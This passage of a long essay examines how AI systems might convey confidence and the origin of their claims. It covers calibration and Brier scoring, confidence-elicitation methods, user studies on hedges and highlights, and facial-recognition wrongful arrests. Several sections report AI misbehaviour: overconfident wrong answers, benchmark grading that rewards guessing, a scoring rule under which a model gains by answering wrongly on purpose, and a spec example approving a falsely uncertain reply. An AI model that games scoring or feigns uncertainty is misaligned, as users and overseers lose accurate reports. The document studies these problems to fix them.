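Confidence in the basis is harder to convey. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state a confidence level but did not define it. According to the university's paper, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, and all put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Policy customers struggled to understand the levels. Questions from senior readers showed that they were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence,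 so the 2015 directive forbids combining them that way.

According to the paper, this did not end the confusion. Its evidence is customers' questions, internal discussions and repeated revisions of agency guidance, so it can't show how many readers were confused or whether separate sentences helped any of them. But it argues convincingly that the confusion persists because the same facts affect both scales. An unreliable source makes an event less likely to have happened as reported and also makes the analyst less confident in the estimate. Analysts apparently tended to write "moderate" for most products, which gave readers almost no information.

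For an AI system, it would probably be better to leave out the level and state the reason. ICD 203 already asks analysts to note causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps, and to explain how these affect the judgment. The officer might then see:

> Halden Marine is probably (55–80%) not under sanctions. The basis for this judgment is that the committee rejected sanctions on 14 March. However, two of the committee's 11 later files did not open, and the search did not cover other governments' lists.

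"Moderate confidence" would have been shorter, but the officer couldn't have done anything about it. Here the officer can open the two files.

### Scoring the probabilities

Stated probabilities can be checked only across many claims, because one false claim at 90 percent doesn't show that the probability was wrong. Suppose a system states 50 claims at 90 percent, of which 40 are true, and another 50 at 60 percent, of which 30 are true. The 60 percent figure matches the results, but the 90 percent figure was too high, since only 80 percent of those claims were true.

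Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Group the claims by stated probability, take the gap between that probability and the share of true claims in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

- The 90 percent group: 40 of 50 are true, which is 80 percent, so the gap is 0.10.
- The 60 percent group: 30 of 50 are true, which is 60 percent, so the gap is 0.
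- Calibration error: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

- 40 true claims at 90 percent: 40 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.4
- 10 false claims at 90 percent: 10 × (0.9 − 0)² = 8.1
- 30 true claims at 60 percent: 30 × (0.6 − 1)² = 4.8
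- 20 false claims at 60 percent: 20 × (0.6 − 0)² = 7.2
- Brier score: 20.5 ÷ 100 = 0.205

The ten confident errors account for 8.1 of the 20.5 points, because squaring punishes large misses heavily.

A system that stated 70 percent for every one of these claims would have a calibration error of zero, better than the original system's, because exactly 70 of the 100 are true. But its numbers wouldn't help a reader decide which claims to check. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher numbers than false ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

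| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 60% for each true claim, 50% for each false one | 0.43 | 0.187 | 1.00 |

The system in the last row has very poor calibration but separates true from false perfectly, so a developer who noticed could repair it by replacing 60 percent with 100 and 50 percent with 0. No relabelling can repair the lazy system. Relabelling can partly repair the original system. Replacing its 90 percent with 80 would bring the calibration error to zero and the Brier score down to 0.200, but the AUC would stay at 0.62.

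The lazy system has also appeared in a real experiment. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested software that decides how firmly a small language model should word its answers. A comparison version stated everything as plain fact, which the scoring treated as 90 percent confidence. About 90 percent of the answers happened to be right, so its calibration error was only 0.0025 to 0.035. The version that hedged according to the evidence scored much worse, at 0.25 to 0.27, even though only its wording helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cochinescu had chosen calibration error as the main test in advance, reported that the hedging version failed it, and then added AUC, a measure of discrimination. Anyone publishing a calibration error should publish such a measure with it.

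### Where the number comes from

A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways. The one that takes the least computation uses token probabilities, the probabilities that the model gave to each word or part of a word as it wrote the answer, which the software might average. But these numbers measure how likely the wording was, not whether the claim is true. "The committee rejected sanctions" and "The committee turned down sanctions" mean the same thing, but the model divides the probability between them, so each looks less certain than the model's behaviour as a whole suggests. A false claim can also get a very high score if it is fluently worded.

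In repeated sampling, software asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers agree. The result reflects the claim more than its wording, because the software can count differently worded answers as the same. The method requires several extra runs per question, and for long answers another model usually has to judge which ones agree. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

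Cochinescu compared these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that got 45 of 60 capital cities right. The sampling method drew eight extra answers to each question. When the software used sampling to set how firmly it worded its answers, the wording had an AUC of 0.66. When it used the average token probability, the AUC was 0.41, worse than chance. In one case, the model gave an outdated capital with an average token probability of 0.94.

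However, the score of 0.41 overstates the weakness of token probabilities. Cochinescu's software also limited how firmly it could word certain kinds of answers, including inferences, most of which were correct. Fluent errors from the model's memory had no such limit, so the software stated them as plain fact. Without these limits, token probabilities reached 0.57, slightly better than chance. The 120 test conversations also drew repeatedly on only 60 facts. When Cochinescu recalculated the uncertainty by fact instead of by conversation, the plausible ranges for both methods included 0.5. The comparison favours sampling only weakly, and a model this small may not resemble current ones.

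The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the results have often been bad. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked models very hard questions and had them state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o got about 3 percent right and had a calibration error of about 90 percentage points, so it was nearly certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. The test is harsh because it was built from questions that leading models had failed, but a model with useful self-knowledge should still have reported lower confidence. Stated confidence was not much use in Ranjan and colleagues' source-memory test either.

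*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length before answering with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The improvement seems to come from trying alternatives and backtracking, which gives a model reasons to revise its confidence as it goes. Better calibration makes verbal confidence more attractive than it was, particularly as it works through any interface and takes little extra compute.

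These results don't justify choosing one method for every system. A builder whose system gives short factual answers could reasonably start with repeated sampling, while one whose system gives long judgments may have to use the model's stated confidence. Either way, the builder needs to test the raw figure on several hundred claims of the kind the system will make. If claims given 90 percent confidence turn out to be true 80 percent of the time, the software should display 80 percent.

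### Why training affects confidence

After its first stage of training, a language model can be quite well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, because that training rewards it for giving each continuation the right probability. Later training can damage this calibration. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's calibration error on part of a standard exam rose from 0.007 before later training to 0.074 after it.

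Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to how developers grade answers. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A developer who trains and selects models on such scores will end up with models that guess, even if nobody wants them to.

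Human analysts have faced something similar. Kent describes officials who demanded an estimate of something nobody could estimate and threatened to go elsewhere if they didn't get one.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and announce the penalty in the question. The instructions name a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

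*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70 percent sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline. The rule has the same form as the earlier one for acting on a match.

In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its older o4-mini answered 24 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined 52 percent. Grading that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With a threshold of 0.5, where each error subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

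Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for made-up answers, because developers will keep optimizing whatever the main leaderboards reward. That is sensible, although publishing a new test is probably easier than persuading everyone to rescore the old ones. But a score at one threshold shows only whether the model was right to answer or decline, not whether a claim stated at 90 percent should have been stated at 78. Checking the stated probabilities requires scoring at several thresholds or comparing them directly with the outcomes.

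Training can also reward the number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and paid it

1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer was right, and −*q*² if it was wrong.

The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. Suppose the model's answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.64 if it states 80 percent, 0.60 if it claims certainty, and 0.55 if it states 50 percent, so it does best by reporting the true chance. When it does, its expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

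A scoring method may lack that last property if it sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would lose about 0.19 points on average. An answer that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of zero would lose nothing, so the model could score higher by being deliberately wrong.

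On a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, ordinary right-or-wrong training left the model with a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the combined reward reduced the error to 0.03 at about the same accuracy. On subjects the model hadn't practised, ordinary training made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it. This is encouraging because it suggests that overconfidence comes partly from what developers choose to reward.

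All of this training needs questions with known answers. Nobody has thousands of settled cases resembling "Halden Marine is probably not under sanctions", and a model calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on judgments about committee minutes. A firm could slowly build such a set by recording its judgments and their later outcomes, though it would learn the outcome more often for some kinds of cases than for others.

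### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning. A model is miscalibrated if it overstates its confidence, but also if it hedges on a claim it has good reason to believe.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five main values include honesty and transparency, which include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

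In the more detailed version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. But explicit instructions could override this. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot built on GPT-4 to conceal that fact. When the user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure", even though the system has been told the answer. There may be good commercial reasons for allowing this, but a developer who wants readers to take "I'm not sure" seriously should never use it as a polite refusal, since "I can't discuss that" would do just as well.

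OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order seems right, but it doesn't tell a model when to answer, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Kalai and colleagues' threshold specifies those differences.

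Models don't always meet the goals these documents set. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In an earlier evaluation on its alignment blog, OpenAI reported better honesty and transparency in newer models, with the later GPT-5 models scoring in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That figure covers the whole Model Spec and doesn't measure calibration specifically, so a builder still has to test the stated probabilities and choose the words for them.

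### Why a probability cannot replace an origin label

An AI output should state a claim's basis as well as its probability. The argument for showing only the probability is fair, but it fails for several reasons. It holds that a perfect probability would already take the claim's origin into account. If a system's recollections were less reliable than its quotations, they would get lower probabilities, and a reader who only wanted to place a bet would need nothing else.

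One reason to label a claim's origin as well as its probability is that stated probabilities are imperfect, and overall calibration figures can hide the errors. Suppose a system states 100 claims at 80 percent. Half are retrieved, and 48 of those 50 are true. The other half are recalled, and 32 of those 50 are true. Since 80 of the 100 are true, the overall calibration error is zero, but the retrieved claims should have been stated at 96 percent and the recalled ones at 64. If claims are labeled by origin, readers can learn to trust the retrieved ones more, and developers can correct each group separately.

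Readers also combine claims. Suppose two reports each raise the chance that a firm is under sanctions from 50 to 70 percent. Together they raise it to about 84 percent if they are independent, but only to 70 percent if both repeat the same press release. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two figures alone. Sources also matter when a committee corrects its minutes, because the software then has to find every likelihood that depended on them, which it can do only if it recorded where each claim came from.

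Stating where a claim comes from also doesn't show how likely it is to be true. Kent complained that "reportedly" carries no evaluative weight, since reports range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. An AI can be 99 percent certain that the minutes record a rejection but only 70 percent certain of its conclusion that Halden Marine is free of sanctions, so a careful answer needs to show which claim a number applies to.

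It is tempting to merge origin and confidence into one choice of wording. Cochinescu did this with a fixed table. The software knew each claim's origin from the route by which it had obtained the claim, and did not ask the model. It then chose the wording as follows:

| Origin | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Decline | Strong hedge | Plain statement |
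| Retrieved | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Plain statement |
| Inferred | Decline | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| Told by the user | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

The full system reduced false statements presented as plain fact from 8.7 percent, when the software hedged nothing, to 1.8 percent, but it answered 83 percent of questions instead of 92.5 percent. Most of the reduction came from using confidence. A version that ignored origin reached 3.0 percent, and the further 1.2-point improvement from including origin was smaller than the two points Cochinescu had set in advance as worthwhile.

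The table also made some of the wording misleading. Answers with a light hedge, meant to indicate a likelihood of about 60 percent, were right 96.8 percent of the time. Nearly all of them were inferences by a fixed rule from a capital city to its continent. Such inferences are much safer than most, so the figure is weak evidence about inference in general. But a reader would have taken the hedge to mean that the answer was doubtful, when the software had added it because of where the answer came from. A separate label could have marked the claim as an inference and left the likelihood at 97 percent.

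User corrections are a more troubling case. Cochinescu's software accepts a correction if the old belief's confidence is below 0.75 or if a stored document supports the correction, and it saves the new belief with a confidence of 0.85. A user with no evidence can therefore replace a weakly held belief, even if a document contradicts the correction, and the software will record the new belief as more certain than the old one. Anyone who saw only the number would think the evidence had improved, and the label "told by the user" is the only sign that it hadn't.

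## Showing the difference to readers

The label "told by the user" is useful only if the compliance officer notices it, understands it and checks the claim. Researchers have tested many ways of marking AI answers. The marks often changed how much people trusted an answer or how they checked it, but seldom changed how many questions people got right.

In the Halden Marine answer, a mark could take any of these forms:

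- Wording: "I'm not sure, but Halden Marine seems to be free of sanctions."
- Numbers: "55–80%" beside the conclusion.
- Highlights: a coloured background behind "no new decision".
- Icons: a small symbol for the committee's website.
- Links: a click on the sentence about 14 March opens the passage in the minutes.
- Panels: one box for search hits and another for the conclusion.

### Hedges in the sentence

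Wording has the best record, though the main evidence is an old experiment, from September 2023. In it, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web as they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems").

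| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a reliable difference to accuracy compared with the plain answers, and this result is weakened by the lack of a reliable difference between the two hedged groups. Readers were less willing to use the system again after first-person hedges than after the other hedges.

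The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people more careful in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong. By these rough figures, random hedging helps only if the AI is right less than about 74 percent of the time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a random hedge would lower accuracy by more than two points.

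Hedges should therefore follow the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such hedges in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

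Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies. Adding a paragraph to justify each label may therefore raise readers' confidence in the answer simply because the text is longer.

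Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" regardless of the model's confidence. When they then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might respond more strongly to such a system once they learned that its hedges reflected its confidence.

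Even in the matched cases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't have better ones. In the medical experiment, people could look things up, which may be why hedges helped there. Likewise, a hedge is much more useful to an officer who can open the minutes and check.

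The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent of those introduced by "I am certain it's". They relied on 52 percent of answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 percent of those introduced by "I'm fairly sure it's", though few writers would intend any difference between the two phrases.

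### Highlights, scores and diagrams

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all of it, and a reader may want to know which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, borrowed much of the medical experiment's design to test this. They gave 192 people eight questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but with different marks:

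- no marks at all
- a bar showing one score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own score
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
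| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the differences in the last column was reliable. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent overall, which is surprising for a display meant to show doubt. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so the two effects cancelled out. The shading was based on token probabilities, so it may have drawn attention to unusual wording instead of doubtful claims.

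A different side effect of the diagram was that people checked less. Those who saw it opened a link on about 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no marks, and they also searched the web less. One of them saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarized the key information. Yet they were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be good if they had judged it better, but their accuracy did not improve.

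Each display calculated the scores differently, so the experiment can't show whether the format or the quality of the scores made the difference. But a designer choosing between products also has to choose the format and scoring method together, and should not assume that more detail leads to more checking.

### Trust and correct decisions

Bad scores might explain these results, so it helps to look at an experiment in which the marks were always right. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, had 148 IBM employees read short biographies generated by ChatGPT, in which 43 percent of the facts were false on average. Human fact-checkers had already labelled every fact. For each of four biographies, the participants judged whether one statement taken from the original text was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia page to check. Five groups saw different versions:

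| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Correct judgments | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

In the last version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". Readers trusted the versions that removed false facts or made them vague more than all the others. But readers of these two versions made reliably more correct judgments only in comparison with readers who saw the false facts highlighted. Their lead over readers of the original text could be chance, since each group had about 30 people. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hiding errors raises trust, but it doesn't prove that hiding them improves decisions.

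The highlighting result is more troubling. Every false fact had a coloured background, so participants could have judged every statement correctly by rejecting the coloured ones. They still got a third of the statements wrong. They may have opened Wikipedia less often because the colours seemed to make checking unnecessary, but that difference was not reliable either.

Earlier studies of highlights had been more encouraging. In a 2024 study that Do and Geyer build on, people found answers easier to check when every phrase was coloured according to a factuality scale, and they preferred that style to the others. In a programming study, highlighting the code that would probably need editing helped programmers finish sooner, although some asked why an AI would point out its own mistakes instead of fixing them. In another study, highlights reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people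 reject more right ones. The programming study is perhaps the best model for designers, because its highlights marked places where the programmer had something to do.

Hiding text is attractive but requires knowing which text to hide. Do and Geyer had human fact-checkers, but most systems would have to use software. Ozturk and Aydiner's contradiction detector did poorly on answers from a live system. If software used it to decide what to delete, it would remove about a third of the good answers and leave nearly half of the invented ones. Readers would see no sign that anything was wrong and, if Do and Geyer's result carries over, would trust the remaining text more.

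The largest recent experiment measured trust but not decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people saw no mark, and others saw a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85 or 30), a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with matching wording.

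The marks had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), answers with a high-confidence mark averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence mark 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. On average, people still rated the low-confidence answers as more accurate than not. Any differences between displays disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

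People trusted answers with percentages least, and reliably less than answers with plain confidence labels or source icons. Since about half the answers were wrong, lower trust was not necessarily a bad result. Source icons did well even though people saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, which suggests that an icon can reassure people who haven't checked the source. In separate interviews with eight users, most said they preferred percentages, so asking people which display they like is a poor way to choose one.

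Links and excerpts fit better with how people already check answers. In a survey of 1,000 American users, also by Warren and colleagues, people most often checked an answer by looking elsewhere online, and many reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common checks. The interviewed users wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim on the same screen, and one said they skipped links when rushed. Showing the sentence from the minutes would spare the officer a click, though Warren and colleagues did not test whether excerpts improve decisions.

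### When readers take origin for truth

Readers may take an origin label as a statement about whether the claim is true. One interviewed user assumed that a very confident chatbot had "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. Another thought a figure of 100 percent meant that the answer matched its source exactly. Several users changed their interpretation during the interview.

The best experimental evidence comes from labels on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. Some labels, such as "AI-generated", described how the image was made, while others addressed its potential to mislead.

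In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second, the researchers systematically combined label elements. Adding "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and adding a warning that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered it by 0.34 compared with no label. So a label that mentioned only the origin reduced belief about as much as an explicit warning did.

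Participants said the origin label had also helped them work out whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated it more helpful for this than the label warning that the image could mislead. This suggests that many readers treat origin as evidence about truth. However, the "AI-generated" label did not reliably change whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, so a change in belief may not affect what people do.

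Every image in these experiments was misleading, so readers were always right to believe it less. Wittenberg and colleagues cite other work in which an AI label made both true and false news headlines seem less accurate, because people assumed that an AI had made up the whole story. A "recalled" label could likewise make readers doubt correct claims, and most of the claims without evidence in Basu's test were correct.

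The opposite mistake is to read "retrieved" as "verified". This is more dangerous in practice because readers then stop checking. Designers could reduce both risks with labels that describe what happened and what remains to be done. For example, "no source looked up" could replace "recalled", and "quoted from the minutes, not checked elsewhere" could replace "retrieved". These studies didn't test such wording, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess.

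### The claims without a mark

If some claims carry a warning, readers may conclude that the rest have passed a check. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this risk for images, where labelling only some of them could make unlabelled fakes look authentic. They did not test it, and the earlier research they cite is mixed.

When software flags some of the claims in an answer, readers are right to trust the unflagged claims more than before but wrong to treat them as verified. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 6 of them false, and the software flags 4 of the false claims and 1 true one. Before the flags appeared, any claim had a 30 percent chance of being false. Of the 15 unflagged claims, 2 are false, or 13 percent. If the software had flagged only 1 false claim and no true ones, 5 of the remaining 19 would be false, or 26 percent, and readers would have little reason to trust them more than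 before.

This may also explain why shaded words made people agree with the AI more. A few red words can make the rest of a sentence look reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues did not examine that possibility, and some of their participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check.

One solution is to mark claims that have support and leave everything else plain. If the software fails to mark a supported claim, the reader wastes a few minutes checking it, whereas if a warning scheme misses an unsupported claim, the claim looks safe and the reader doesn't check it. Do and Geyer's results slightly support this idea. People judged 78 percent of statements correctly when the true facts were highlighted and 66 percent when the false ones were, though the difference was not reliable. The scheme also works only if readers know what an unmarked sentence means, which a fixed line such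 as "Sentences without a source have not been checked" would make explicit.

### A warning on a police report

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The match report was labelled in capital letters as an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. Despite this clear label, Williams, who had not been in the shop, spent about 30 hours in custody.

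Before arresting Williams, the police put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked it out. But the contractor hadn't seen the theft, only the same video. Facial recognition software finds people who look like the person in the image, so a witness who knows only the image is likely to choose the same wrong face. The line-up would therefore confirm false matches nearly as often as true ones. The warning required more evidence but didn't specify what kind, and the people acting on it accepted a nearly worthless check.

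Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000. The police also agreed not to arrest anyone or put them in a photo line-up based solely on a facial recognition match.

According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says that the department's own policy allowed matches to be used only as leads, not to establish identity. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit against the detective and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the allegations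 are true.

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*, 2026). She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026). Another wrongful-arrest suit, in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how the police department trained its officers (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026). In June 2026, a man in Florida sued several law enforcement agencies (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI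 facial recognition technology led to wrongful*, 2026).

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody has published how many matches the police received or how many they properly treated as leads. Any such count also omits people who were wrongly arrested but never sued. The cases do show that police can still take the action a label warns against, even when the label is prominent and accurate and their department's policy repeats it.

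### Fewer marks, or a locked button

A common objection to marking claims is that readers will stop noticing the marks. The compliance officer at the bank in the earlier example would dismiss about 21 false alarms for every true hit, and most people in that position would soon look less carefully. Labeling every sentence with an origin, a level of support and a probability would give the officer even more to ignore.

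This objection is plausible and has some evidence behind it, but it is mostly untested. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labels lost some of their effect with repeated exposure, and some of their own participants missed the label at first even though they saw only one post. Villavicencio and colleagues let readers set a threshold below which words were not shaded, because they were worried about clutter. But the experiments on AI answers described above each lasted a single session, so they can't show how a reader behaves after six months of daily use.

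That is a good reason to leave some claims unmarked, but a weak reason to mark none. For each claim, a designer can ask whether the reader would act differently if it were false. If "Other governments keep their own lists" were false, the officer would have less to worry about and would still release the payment. If "The later minutes contain no new decision" were false, the officer might have to stop the payment. The second claim should therefore have a visible mark, while the first can go in a details view.

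This approach has two weaknesses. The software has to identify the decision the reader faces, which is easy in a payment system but often impossible in a general chatbot. It also leaves more claims unmarked, so it needs the fixed line about unmarked sentences more than other schemes do.

A stronger reply is to stop relying on the reader's attention and have the software lock the "Release payment" button until the officer records a check. Villavicencio and colleagues mention a related approach called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that found this can reduce overreliance. Requiring a recorded check goes further, and none of the experiments above tested it.

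With a lock, people will tick the box without doing the check, so the designer should ask for something the officer can learn only by checking, such as the registration number printed in the minutes. The form also has to require evidence that doesn't depend on the original match. In the Williams case, the police did carry out a check and could truthfully have recorded it, but that check relied on the match. For a face, independent evidence might be a phone record or a receipt placing the person near the scene, but not a line-up built around the software's suggestion. Detroit's settlement contains such a rule, though officers can break a written rule more easily than they can get past a locked button.

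Locks also take time, and if a bank locked every payment, its staff would soon look for ways around the locks. As with acting on a bare match, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, so a lock suits an arrest for a past theft better than a suspicious card payment.

### The Halden Marine answer in two formats

In the first format, the marks are part of the text:

> Halden Marine is probably (55–80%) not under sanctions. I inferred this from the committee's records; it is not stated there. According to the minutes of 14 March, "The committee considered sanctions against Halden Marine and rejected them." Nine of the 11 later files contain no new decision, and the other two did not open. I did not check other governments' lists or an unsourced claim that the firm has been under sanctions since 2023.

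The second format uses panels and a lock:

| Panel | Contents |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Halden Marine is probably (55–80%) not under sanctions. |
| In the documents | 14 March: "The committee considered sanctions against Halden Marine and rejected them." Nine of 11 later files: no new decision. |
| Not checked | Two later files. Other governments' lists. An unsourced claim of sanctions since 2023. |
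| Search hits (closed until opened) | "Halden" and "sanctions" both occur in the minutes of 14 March. |
| Release payment (locked) | Enter what the two missing files and the other governments' lists show, or the name of the manager who approved going ahead without them. |

The first format leaves out the string hit. Once the reader has the sentence from the minutes, the hit adds no information and could be misread, so removing it is better than attaching a warning. Both formats keep the recalled claim about 2023 and mark it as unsourced, because it may well be false, but the officer would have to stop the payment if it were true. A better system would have responded to the claim by searching the other lists before answering.

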